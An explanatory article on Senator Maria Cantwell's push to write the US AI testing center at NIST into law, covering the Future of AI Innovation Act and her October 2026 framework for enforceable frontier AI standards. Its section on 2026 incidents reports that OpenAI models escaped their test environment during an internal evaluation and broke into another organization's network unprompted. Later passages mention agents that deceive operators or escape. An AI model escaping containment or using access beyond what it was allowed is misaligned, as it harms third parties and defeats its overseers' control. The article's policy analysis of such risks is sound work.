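# Senator Maria Cantwell and the effort to write the US AI Safety Institute into law

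## Cantwell's role and the testing body she wants in law

Maria Cantwell is a Democratic senator from Washington State and the ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party) of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Since 2024 she has tried to establish the federal government's AI testing office in law. The Commerce Department opened the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The office has changed its name twice, and no act of Congress requires it to exist.

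Cantwell wants Congress to codify, or authorize, the US AI Safety Institute, meaning to establish by law a body that so far exists only by executive decision. Her main bill for this is the Future of AI Innovation Act, which she introduced in 2024 and again in 2026. In October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), she added a set of principles for how Congress should regulate AI. The models at issue are mostly frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

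### The Commerce Committee and her posts on it

The committee handles subjects from pipelines and civil aviation to sports. It also covers technology research and policy, and "standards and measurement", according to the Senate rules reproduced in the encyclopedia article *United States Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*. A bill about the testing office goes to this committee because standards and measurement are NIST's work. Cantwell also has local reasons to sit on it. Mintz and Beasley (2020) pointed out in *what a senate flip means for transportation* that the committee oversees several very large companies in her state, including Boeing, Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon and Microsoft now build and sell AI systems.

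She became the committee's ranking member at the start of 2019, giving up the same position on the Energy Committee. Mintz and Beasley thought she had made the switch with a future Democratic majority in mind. Democrats took the majority in early 2021, and she became chair. In November 2022 she confirmed to reporters that she meant to stay on (Communications Daily, *Cantwell Plans to Stay Senate Commerce Chair; Thune Remaining Communications GOP Lead*, 2022). She held the post until January 2025, when Republicans took over the Senate and Ted Cruz of Texas replaced her. John Thune of South Dakota had more seniority on the committee than Cruz, but he became Senate Republican leader, which left the chair open to Cruz (Bloomberg Law, *Cruz to Prioritize AI, Jobs, Space as Senate Commerce Chair*, 2024). Cantwell has been ranking member since.

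The two posts differ mostly in control of the calendar. A chair decides which hearings the committee holds and which bills it votes on. A ranking member can question witnesses and offer amendments, but has to request a hearing. In early December 2026, Cantwell wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to answer in public for his department's handling of advanced AI chips that had reached China. Although his department falls within the Commerce Committee's jurisdiction, she had to write to Cruz and the chair of the Banking Committee requesting a joint session on December 17. The letter appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026).

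A chair has less freedom with subpoenas. *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that the Commerce Committee generally needs the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote to issue one, though it may change that rule in January. The chair's party normally holds most of the seats, so the rule is more likely to delay a determined chair than to stop one. A chair also can't turn a bill into law alone. The committee approved Cantwell's bill in 2024, when she was chair, but the bill did not become law.

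Democrats won back the Senate majority on November 3, 2026, according to the projection in CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). A week later, K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) put their gain at seven seats or more, for a majority of at least 54. Cantwell already holds her party's top seat on the committee, so she is likely to become chair in January 2027. The majority party picks chairs through a mix of seniority, party rules and internal votes, and Jenner & Block note that seniority has historically counted most. Her position is not yet settled, because K&L Gates expect the parties to agree on committee posts informally over the winter and make them official only when the new Congress convenes. The day after the vote, OPB's *6 PNW lawmakers could gain powerful positions as Democrats flip Congress*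 (2026) placed Democrats from Oregon and Washington in direct line for several chairs but called it unclear who would get which. It also noted that President Trump can veto legislation, which would include any bill Cantwell might bring to the floor.

### The FUTURE of AI Act

Cantwell was working on AI legislation before the testing office existed. In 2017 she and Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which mainly proposed a standing panel of outside experts to advise the government. Congress later wrote such a panel, the National AI Advisory Committee, into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which passed as part of the annual defense policy bill. *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, a press release from her side of the Senate Commerce Committee, credits the 2017 act with creating the advisory committee,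 though the link was a little less direct.

The advisory committee makes recommendations but does not test models, and companies have no obligations to it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, parts of the Future of AI Innovation Act, including a plan for research collaboration with other countries, started as recommendations in the panel's reports. Unlike the testing office, the panel has a mandate set by statute. A Commerce Secretary who dislikes the panel can ignore its advice or be slow to appoint members, but only Congress can repeal the mandate.

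### The center at NIST

Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary under President Biden, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute continued under new management and soon got a new name.

The center's work has changed less than its name. It writes voluntary standards, which are published technical guidelines or tests that companies may use but do not have to follow. It also tests models, but only with the developers' consent. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In tests before release, government staff try the model on tasks in areas such as hacking and biology, where a capable model could do serious damage. They report their findings to the company,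 which decides what to do about them. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing and joint research.

Much of this depends on the companies' goodwill. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke, compares the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards. The AI center can test a model if its developer provides access, but it cannot prescribe anything. The companies' commitments are voluntary too. Under Biden, the leading developers agreed to share details of their models and follow the administration's guidelines on testing. In September 2026, Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a new pact, but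 his administration has not said how it will check compliance.

The center is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, says in a statement supporting Cantwell's bill that the British body has ten times the funding and ten times the staff. The trade group was arguing for more resources, so the ABC News figure is the safer one for funding, but the gap is large either way. Some of the companies whose models the center tests would like it to be bigger, including OpenAI, which has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

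In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios read the change as a sign that the administration was moving away from safety and toward rapid growth of the technology. On September 29, 2026 Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) as the start of an era. NIST revised its 2017 web page on the subject the next day, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence*. By October 12 news reports were calling the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

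### What it means to have no statute

A Commerce Secretary created the center, so a Commerce Secretary can also abolish or remake it. Lutnick took the word "safety" out of its name and changed its emphasis without a vote in Congress, and he could also shrink it without one by moving its staff to other work. The renamings do little harm in themselves, but they make the center awkward to legislate about. The bill Cantwell reintroduced in February 2026 would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that was no longer in use by the autumn.

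Events in 2026 showed what else the executive branch can do with such a body. The center's director lost the job in April within days of being hired, and a replacement resigned after a few months. The center has had no permanent leader since, and the head of NIST is also its acting director. Sometime before August, the center stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News also reported staff departures.

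On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story, the three would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the center. That would have been around April, when the center was losing its director. In November two former government officials, who requested anonymity to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

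One account describes a planned transfer of three people and the other an informal reporting line, and both rely on unnamed sources. Both point to a larger White House role in running the center, which seems safe to accept, but it is much less clear whether anyone has put the new arrangement in writing.

A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. This explanation has some merit. The center has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Reuters, and an office without a permanent head would struggle to get two bureaucracies to act on its findings. In the same month, Trump also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across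 the government. Some observers think the center could gain from the change, because officials closer to the president may get more attention and perhaps more money.

Critics told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could politicize judgments on serious matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might soften or bury results to suit the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make such policy. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, and instead pointed in a statement to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers.

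The worry is about what could happen, but publication has already stopped, which makes the worry harder to settle because outsiders can no longer compare what the center finds with what the administration announces. Still, the halt came before the planned transfer became public, and no official has explained the halt. Poor coordination might explain why three officials should change offices, but it does not obviously explain why the reports stopped.

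A statute would have done most to protect the center's name and its place in government. If Congress had established the center within NIST by law, a secretary could not have abolished it or formally handed its duties to another office without going back to Congress. An informal reporting line would have been harder to prevent by law, because the Commerce Secretary and the head of NIST both work for the president. A statute would not have guaranteed a permanent director either, since agencies with a firm basis in law also go without one, sometimes for years. The center would have had a duty to publish only if Congress had written one into the law.

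Authorizing a body permits it to exist and receive funds, but the funds themselves come from the spending bills Congress passes each year. Congress could codify the center and leave it with the same $10 million.

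## The Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024 and 2026

Cantwell and Todd Young have introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act twice, in April 2024 and February 2026. Both versions would give the center a basis in law but leave AI companies free to ignore it. Much of the bill concerns other things, including shared testing facilities, prizes, government data and cooperation with allies.

### The center's duties in the 2026 bill

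The current version is S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. It would give the director of NIST 90 days from enactment to establish a Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation within the agency. The center would assist companies and federal agencies in "developing voluntary best practices for the robust assessment of artificial intelligence systems". Organizations that write technical standards could then draw on those practices.

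The bill gives the center 17 functions, which is a lot of work for an office with $10 million a year. The center would assess AI systems, support red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and check whether current tests work. It would develop ways to detect and label AI-generated text, images and video, and study safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Some of the other functions have little to do with testing, such as keeping a list of occupations that need AI training, examining weak points in the supply of computer chips, and looking at how the government might use AI against fraud.

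Several clauses keep the work voluntary. The center may assess systems only with "publicly available or voluntarily provided information", so it could not make a developer hand over a model. The testing standards it supports are to be "voluntary, consensus-based". NIST is not a regulator now, and another clause denies its director "any enforcement authority that was not in effect" before the act.

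NIST would also have 180 days to set up a consortium of companies, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups to support the center. The director would consult the consortium at least quarterly and report to Congress each year on what its members had contributed. NIST already runs such a consortium, so here too the bill would mostly give an existing body a legal basis.

### Testbeds, prizes, data and alliances

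A testbed is a shared facility or computing environment for testing AI systems under controlled conditions. Within a year of enactment, the head of NIST and the Energy Secretary would jointly start a testbed program, in coordination with the National Science Foundation. The Energy Department's national laboratories have very large computers and experience with classified work. The program would give priority to security problems such as autonomous hacking and biological or nuclear threats, using classified testbeds where necessary. Officials would also have to consider models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, that could help someone create a pandemic.

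Companies that sell foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) could voluntarily submit them for testing. Voluntary testing would also cover AI agents and robots built on such models. The testbed program would end after seven years, while the center has no end date.

NIST and the National Science Foundation would have to reimburse the laboratories for computing time and expertise unless officials waived the requirement, and the Commerce Department could not spend the Energy Department's money. Because large models are expensive to test, this clause could limit the program more than anything in its list of tasks.

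The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy could also run "grand challenges", in which agencies set a hard technical problem and award a prize for solving it. The bill suggests 14 areas, ranging from ship propulsion and detecting fentanyl at the border to explaining how AI models work internally and preventing their misuse. Winning companies would have to be incorporated and based in the United States, and individual winners would have to be citizens or permanent residents.

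The same office would set priorities for making government data available to train and evaluate AI systems, and identify 20 datasets to prioritize. It would favor data that private companies are unlikely to pay for. The sponsors expect this to help small and medium businesses, which often have less data than large ones.

The head of NIST would seek alliances with "like-minded governments" to promote standards developed in the United States. China could not join until the US Trade Representative found that it had met its World Trade Organization commitments. Even then, senior officials would have to give Congress a national security justification and explain how they would handle human rights concerns.

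### Confidentiality, foreign control, hiring and money

A company that gives the center information would decide which parts are confidential. Those parts would be exempt from public records requests, and only the company and the center could see them. NIST's director could release combined information with identifying details removed.

This should make companies more willing to cooperate, but it could keep a serious warning from reaching people who need it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, recommended in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) an exception for sharing material relevant to national security with the Defense and Homeland Security departments. It also wanted the bill to clarify that the rule on identifying details covers users' data and does not bar publication of a model's name. The 2026 bill adopts neither suggestion. It also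 does not require publication of test results for particular models, so passing it would not by itself restart the reports that the center stopped publishing in 2026.

Any organization that a "covered nation" controls or could influence would be barred from the center's resources. The term comes from defense law and refers to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The bill would raise the number of critical technical experts NIST may appoint under a special authority from 15 to 30, and extend that authority to the end of 2035. The Future of Life Institute treated the 30 as a limit on the center's staff and called it extremely restrictive. That seems to be a misreading, because the limit applies only to the special authority and NIST could still hire in the ordinary way. But the bill authorizes no sum of money for the center or the testbeds, so it is unclear whether NIST could pay more people.

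### How the text changed between 2024 and 2026

In July 2024, Cantwell and Young replaced the April text of their bill with a quite different substitute, which the Commerce Committee then amended. The committee's December print, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), shows the struck April text next to the new one.

| | April 2024 text | December 2024 committee text | February 2026 text |
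|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Cantwell | Cantwell | Young |
| Name of the center | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Kind of AI development its guidance should serve | "safe" | "reliable and secure" | "secure" |
| Number of listed functions | 20 | 7 | 17 |
| Director of the center | Reports to the head of NIST | No provision | No provision |
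| Public reports on model tests | Allowed where officials think them appropriate | No provision | No provision |
| Sum authorized for the center | None | None | None |

Most of the safety language was removed while Biden was in office and Cantwell was chair, so the change of president doesn't explain most of the cuts. The April text had the institute research model safety and develop guidelines for tracking incidents in which AI systems caused harm. It also provided for testing foundation models for accuracy and bias. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024), which Cantwell and Young wrote for the July committee meeting, contains none of these provisions, so the main thing left to remove by 2026 was the word "safety" in the center's name.

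The substitute also dropped the clause creating a director, whom the head of NIST would have appointed and supervised. The Future of Life Institute warned in November 2024 that the omission could hinder decisions and coordination, especially in the first year. The clause has not been restored, although the center has since gone months without a permanent leader and some of its officials have reportedly begun answering to the White House.

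The bill's requirements for reporting to Congress also became narrower. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024) describes the April text, under which the institute's director would report on both the institute and the testbeds. Since July 2024, the progress report has covered only the testbeds, with a separate yearly report on the consortium.

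The sponsors' descriptions of the bill do not reflect these cuts. In February 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats still promised that the center would develop "clear transparency documentation standards for AI systems". The April 2024 text called for voluntary guidelines on such documentation, but the 2026 bill does not mention them.

No version of the bill authorized money for the center. The April text would have let the center's director accept gifts. The December text would have created a foundation to support NIST, with $500,000 to $1.25 million a year from money Congress had already authorized for the agency. The 2026 bill includes neither provision.

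Young took over as lead sponsor once Republicans controlled the Senate and the White House, which probably made the bill easier to present to his own party. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) says the new version reflects Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center. The bill cites the Action Plan, but it also still cites Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had revoked 13 months earlier.

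### The bill's path through Congress

Cantwell introduced the bill on April 18, 2024, with Young, John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Five more senators had joined by December, including Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. The committee planned to take up the bill in May but pulled it from the agenda, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). Cruz, then the ranking member, filed dozens of amendments to the committee's bills, Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported the day before the delayed meeting took place.

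On July 29, more than 45 companies, technology organizations and AI safety groups urged Congress to pass the bill and codify the institute, according to a committee press release reposted by Public (2024). OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill that week (Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*). The committee approved it by voice vote on July 31, so there is no record of how each senator voted. Support for federal AI bills was not unanimous. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) lists seven votes against a related bill on AI research that day.

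One of Cruz's amendments would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year ban on Biden's AI order and anything similar, but no other senator supported it. Several others aimed at the order also failed, MeriTalk reported. But the committee adopted a Cruz amendment on what he saw as ideological rules for AI. It would have required the president, within seven days, to forbid federal agencies from promoting 13 listed ideas. Most concerned race and sex in general, but the last four concerned AI, including the idea that developers should assess their systems for unequal effects on different groups. Critics told IT Brew (2024) that the amendment was meant to undo protections in Biden's order.

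The committee also added the conditions on China, which came from Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, and the ban on organizations under foreign control. A third addition would require outside fellows and contractors who work for agencies under the act to certify that they are not doing work reserved for government employees, and inspectors general would check each year who was paying them. All three additions are in the 2026 bill, but Cruz's directive is not.

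After the November 2024 election, supporters hoped to attach a version of the bill to the annual defense act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who led much of the House's work on AI, said in NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* that he was "very optimistic". Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) attributed the attempt's failure to a few Republican holdouts in the Senate and named only Cruz, who considered the AI bills an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

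Cruz could do this from the minority because congressional leaders usually add outside bills to the defense act only when the senior members of the relevant committees in both parties agree. The delays made his objection more effective because the committee did not file its text with the full Senate until December 18, about two weeks before that Congress ended, which left almost no time to pass a contested bill separately. The bill expired in early January 2025.

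Young, Cantwell, Blackburn and Hickenlooper introduced the new version on February 26, 2026. The Senate sent it the same day to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chairs. The bill has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a third time.

### Arguments over codifying the center

Cantwell has publicly argued for the bill largely in terms of economic leadership. When she introduced the first version, she said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill* that it would ensure the United States "will lead on AI for decades to come". In 2026 she added that testbeds and prizes would help companies and consumers use AI safely and securely.

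Some of her supporters emphasized the testing more. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, called the center the government's core in-house capacity for evaluating frontier AI systems. The Alliance for Secure AI argued that American leadership is worth little if people can't trust the models. The Software & Information Industry Association wanted the center to have the authority to do more, and compared it with its much larger British counterpart. The comparison shows the center is under-resourced, but it is a better argument for a larger appropriation than for this bill, which provides no money.

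The Future of Life Institute thought that relying on voluntary cooperation would probably limit what the center could achieve. It also objected to the bill's indirect wording, which would have the center "supporting" red-teaming and "coordinating" on testbeds instead of running tests itself. Companies have given the center access to important models without being legally required to. But a company with something to hide is the most likely to refuse, and the bill would give the center no recourse if it did.

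Cruz objected for nearly the opposite reason. In his opening statement on July 31, 2024, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he described the committee's AI bills as first steps toward heavy-handed European regulation. He argued that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy. He called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He expected large companies to be protected from competitors and innovation to move to China.

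The endorsements from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft fit this account, but the bill's lack of requirements for those companies could explain them equally well. Rules protect large companies when smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them, and this bill imposes no such rules. Cruz's argument is stronger as a prediction about later Congresses, which could make voluntary standards compulsory more easily if a permanent body were already writing them. Cantwell's turn toward enforceable standards in October 2026 gives his argument some support.

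Young told Axios in December 2024 that no one had ever offered "a substantive objection" to the policy, and that he was "happy to call it something else" and edit the text. He was too quick to dismiss the critics, though Cruz's opening statement did not identify any clause in the bill that would regulate anyone. Blackburn had answered the fear of regulation more directly when the sponsors introduced the bill, pointing out that it would require the government to identify regulatory barriers to AI innovation. The 2026 version still requires a report on those barriers within a year. The sponsors have not offered a comparable answer to the complaint that voluntary standards bind no one, because they present voluntary standards as an advantage.

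### The House versions

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also put the center near the front of his House draft, in Section 101 of the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). The establishing clause of H.R. 8516, posted on Bill Sponsor, uses the Senate bill's name for the center but gives it a broader purpose. It covers research and evaluation of the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems, while the Senate bill's section on the center does not contain the word "safety".

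The two bills also differ on funding. H.R. 8516 would require NIST to establish the center only if Congress provides the money ("subject to the availability of appropriations"). The Senate bill sets its 90-day deadline without that condition. An earlier House bill from 2024, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would have authorized $10 million for the center's first year, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the section creating the center would have expired after six years.

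## From voluntary standards to required audits

Until the summer of 2026, Cantwell mostly described AI standards as a way to help American companies grow and export. She now wants federal safety standards that developers of frontier models must meet, and an independent audit of each model the standards cover before its release.

### Standards as help for exporters

In July 2024, the month her committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, Cantwell chaired a hearing on AI and privacy. Her speech, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Cantwell Opening Remarks at Hearing on AI's Acceleration*, was more about personal data than dangerous models. She said adding AI to existing surveillance was "like putting fuel on a campfire in the middle of a windstorm". Data brokers had passed on details of a Seattle man's driving, and his car insurance rose by 21%. Scammers were cloning voices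 to pose as relatives who needed money, and Russian operators had used AI to create fake users on the social network X.

Cantwell wanted binding laws to address these problems. She promoted a privacy bill she wrote with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a House Republican from Washington State, and announced another with Marsha Blackburn on watermarks for AI-generated content. So she was already willing to regulate what AI companies did with data, though her bill on testing their models left everything voluntary.

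On May 8, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. "We are going to move fast because we are going to set standards," Cantwell told them. She wanted the standards to encourage wide distribution of American chips and AI technology, with partner countries following American rules. She also objected to the president using export controls as a bargaining tool in trade talks. Su agreed the country needed an export strategy and said allies "in the very broadest sense" should get American technology with appropriate controls. The committee's account of the hearing, *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, does not mention testing models for safety.

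Cantwell explained the link between standards and exports more fully on September 10, 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, testified about Trump's AI Action Plan. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Opening Statement*, she compared the American "export stack" (the chips, software and other technology the country sells together) to an operating system. A country that builds on one operating system tends to keep buying products that work with it, and the company behind the system strongly influences the technical rules. She did not want China to get that position in the Middle East's data centers.

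Cantwell called her alternative a "Tech NATO". Other countries would adopt the best American products, American standards would spread with them, and together they would help stop "bad actors" with weaker standards or security. Her statement did not name members or propose a treaty, so the idea was closer to a trade policy than a military alliance.

Cruz announced his SANDBOX Act at the same hearing. According to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), his bill would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that obstruct their AI work. Cantwell thanked Kratsios for treating standards "as a way for the industry to move fast". Both senators promised speed, but Cantwell expected common standards to bring it, while Cruz wanted fewer rules.

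Cantwell was still making much the same case in January 2026. At an event with Todd Young, she called a federal standard important and argued for steady research funding, innovation outside the expensive coastal cities, and alliances to secure the supply chain (Nextgov/FCW, *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard*, 2026). She raised security throughout, but mostly as a quality of American products. She did not ask in any of these remarks that companies pass a test before releasing a model.

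### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes the incident without naming the victim. During an internal evaluation, the models escaped their testing environment and broke into another organization's network without being told to.

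At a July 30 hearing on telecommunications, Cantwell brought up the attack and argued against "self-certification", in which companies judge the safety of their own products. It "certainly hasn't worked out in aviation", she said, according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Intelligent Networks* (2026). Aircraft makers do much of their own certification work under federal supervision, which drew heavy criticism after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Cantwell also worried that models could help people engineer drug-resistant germs, enrich uranium or design triggers for nuclear bombs.

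Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, a witness at the hearing, told Cantwell that the government employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts and should use all of them to test models before release. He said no other field responds to "massive safety and national security concerns" with paperwork. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* presents this as her position too.

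This was a clear departure from S. 3952, the bill she had co-sponsored five months earlier. That bill has the government test models whose developers agree, so it does not set up self-certification, but a developer that declines would be left certifying itself.

In September Cantwell warned of autonomous AI "swarms", large numbers of AI agents acting together, and pointed to recent security breaches and alarm within the industry. Schlosser (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI 'swarms'*, also reported her complaint that Congress had "lost three years" on independent safety testing for frontier models. The AI Safety Institute was founded about three years earlier. Her 2024 bill would have only partly made up for this delay, because it kept testing voluntary and provided no money for the center.

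On September 23, Cantwell joined 16 colleagues in asking Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on frontier AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, whom he was due to meet the next day. Their letter, included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, cites unspecified "safety incidents" as evidence that unregulated testing and release threaten infrastructure. The senators wanted the talks to cover standards for development and testing, monitoring of models, and human control over autonomous systems. They also asked for technical ways to verify that each side complied.

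The request is hard to reconcile with a "Tech NATO", which was partly a plan for keeping China out of foreign markets, or with S. 3952, which would bar China from its standards alliances unless China met strict conditions. Cantwell had prepared for the request in July, when she told Ramzanali that Congress should look at how nuclear non-proliferation regimes had worked. Arms control usually requires a rival to sign the agreement. She could consistently want both to outsell China and to agree with it on limits, but the two aims call for different negotiations, and she has not said which should take priority if they conflict.

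### The October 2026 framework

Semafor reported that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, was already negotiating a safety bill with Cruz and Thune, and that Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear risks. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29. Cantwell was not involved in negotiating Thune's bill.

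She published her own framework on October 7. The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026) described it as a bet that public anxiety, fast-moving events and appeals from parts of the industry would get Congress to act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles, and Roll Call supplied more detail on several of them:

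1. Enforceable federal standards. NIST would write measurable standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, in coordination with other agencies, and update them as AI changes.
2. Continuous testing and auditing. Government and independent experts would keep testing models, and independent auditors would confirm that the models met the standards.
3. Transparency and accountability. Developers would publicly disclose risks and what they were doing about them, and would have to report safety incidents.
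4. Public-private partnerships. Government and industry would work together on "defensive AI" against AI-powered cyberattacks, and federal agencies would help states and cities protect essential services.
5. Protections for children, support for workers and human oversight of consequential decisions. This includes money for worker training.
6. Global cooperation, led by the United States, on common safety and security standards.

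The standards would have to address cyberattacks that use AI, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They would also cover loss of human control, automated improvement of AI systems, and agents that escape from secure testing environments, as OpenAI's models had done in July. Systems with dangerous capabilities would get closer review. Incident reports would have to include "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

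Open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would get separate standards. Cantwell wants these to reduce catastrophic misuse and to give developers clear enough guidance to keep the United States ahead in open-source AI. The two goals conflict most at release, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Continuous testing might find a dangerous flaw afterwards, but the developer would have no reliable way to fix every copy, so for these models the audit before release matters more than anything that comes later.

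A Democratic committee aide, speaking anonymously, told Roll Call that testing might be divided between government experts and outside testers. The aide said government experts would be the natural choice for checking whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers might be better at finding out whether AI agents deceive their operators or try to escape.

According to the announcement, Cantwell has promoted many of the principles for years. This is true of the partnerships, worker training and global standards, but the required audit and mandatory NIST standards are new. Companies have long worked with NIST voluntarily. They might share less with an agency whose findings could keep a product off the market, which is one reason to give enforcement to a different body.

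### What the framework leaves open

The framework contains no legislative text, and the aide said it could become more than one bill. The aide said enforcement "will have to come out during discussions" and might include civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation. Cantwell's announcement applies the audit to "covered models", but its section on standards sets no threshold of computing power or capability for a model to count as covered.

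A House bill from July shows one way to fill the gaps in Cantwell's plan. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, which the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could enforce. A federal under secretary would license independent verification organizations, and each very large frontier developer would have to hire one for ongoing assessment. Cantwell has yet to say whether the government would license her auditors, who would choose and pay them, or how long their audits could take.

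### One model under both plans

Suppose a developer plans to release a frontier model in a month. The developer's own tests suggest that the model could help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus, but its staff disagree about how much it would help.

Under S. 3952, the developer could ask the center to test the model or submit it to one of the new testbeds. Several companies already do something like this. In May 2026 the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. If government biologists told the developer that the model gives substantial help, the developer could add safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead on schedule. The developer could also mark the information it supplied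 as confidential, and it would face no penalty for skipping the test.

Under the framework, NIST would first have to write a standard on biological risk, with some measure of how much help from a model is too much and what safeguards are sufficient. Government experts would test for weapons risks, and outside testers might look for deception and attempts to escape. An independent auditor would then compare the results and the developer's safeguards with the standard. If the model fell short, the developer would have to improve it and repeat the audit, and the month's schedule would probably slip. The developer would also have to publish the main risks and its measures against them, and testing would continue after release. If the developer released the model without an audit, the consequences would depend on a law that Cantwell has not yet drafted.

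Neither plan's check on release would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models internally. To prevent a similar incident, federal standards would have to govern how developers run and contain unreleased models. Cantwell's first principle covers development as well as deployment, and her list of risks includes escapes from testing. But an auditor who arrives shortly before release would see little of how the developer ran and contained the model during testing. Trahan's bill would address part of the problem by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use.

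### The White House Accord

Eight days before Cantwell published her framework, Trump and the leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary alternative. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment focuses on independent audits and on companies' internal controls for monitoring the capabilities of their own models.

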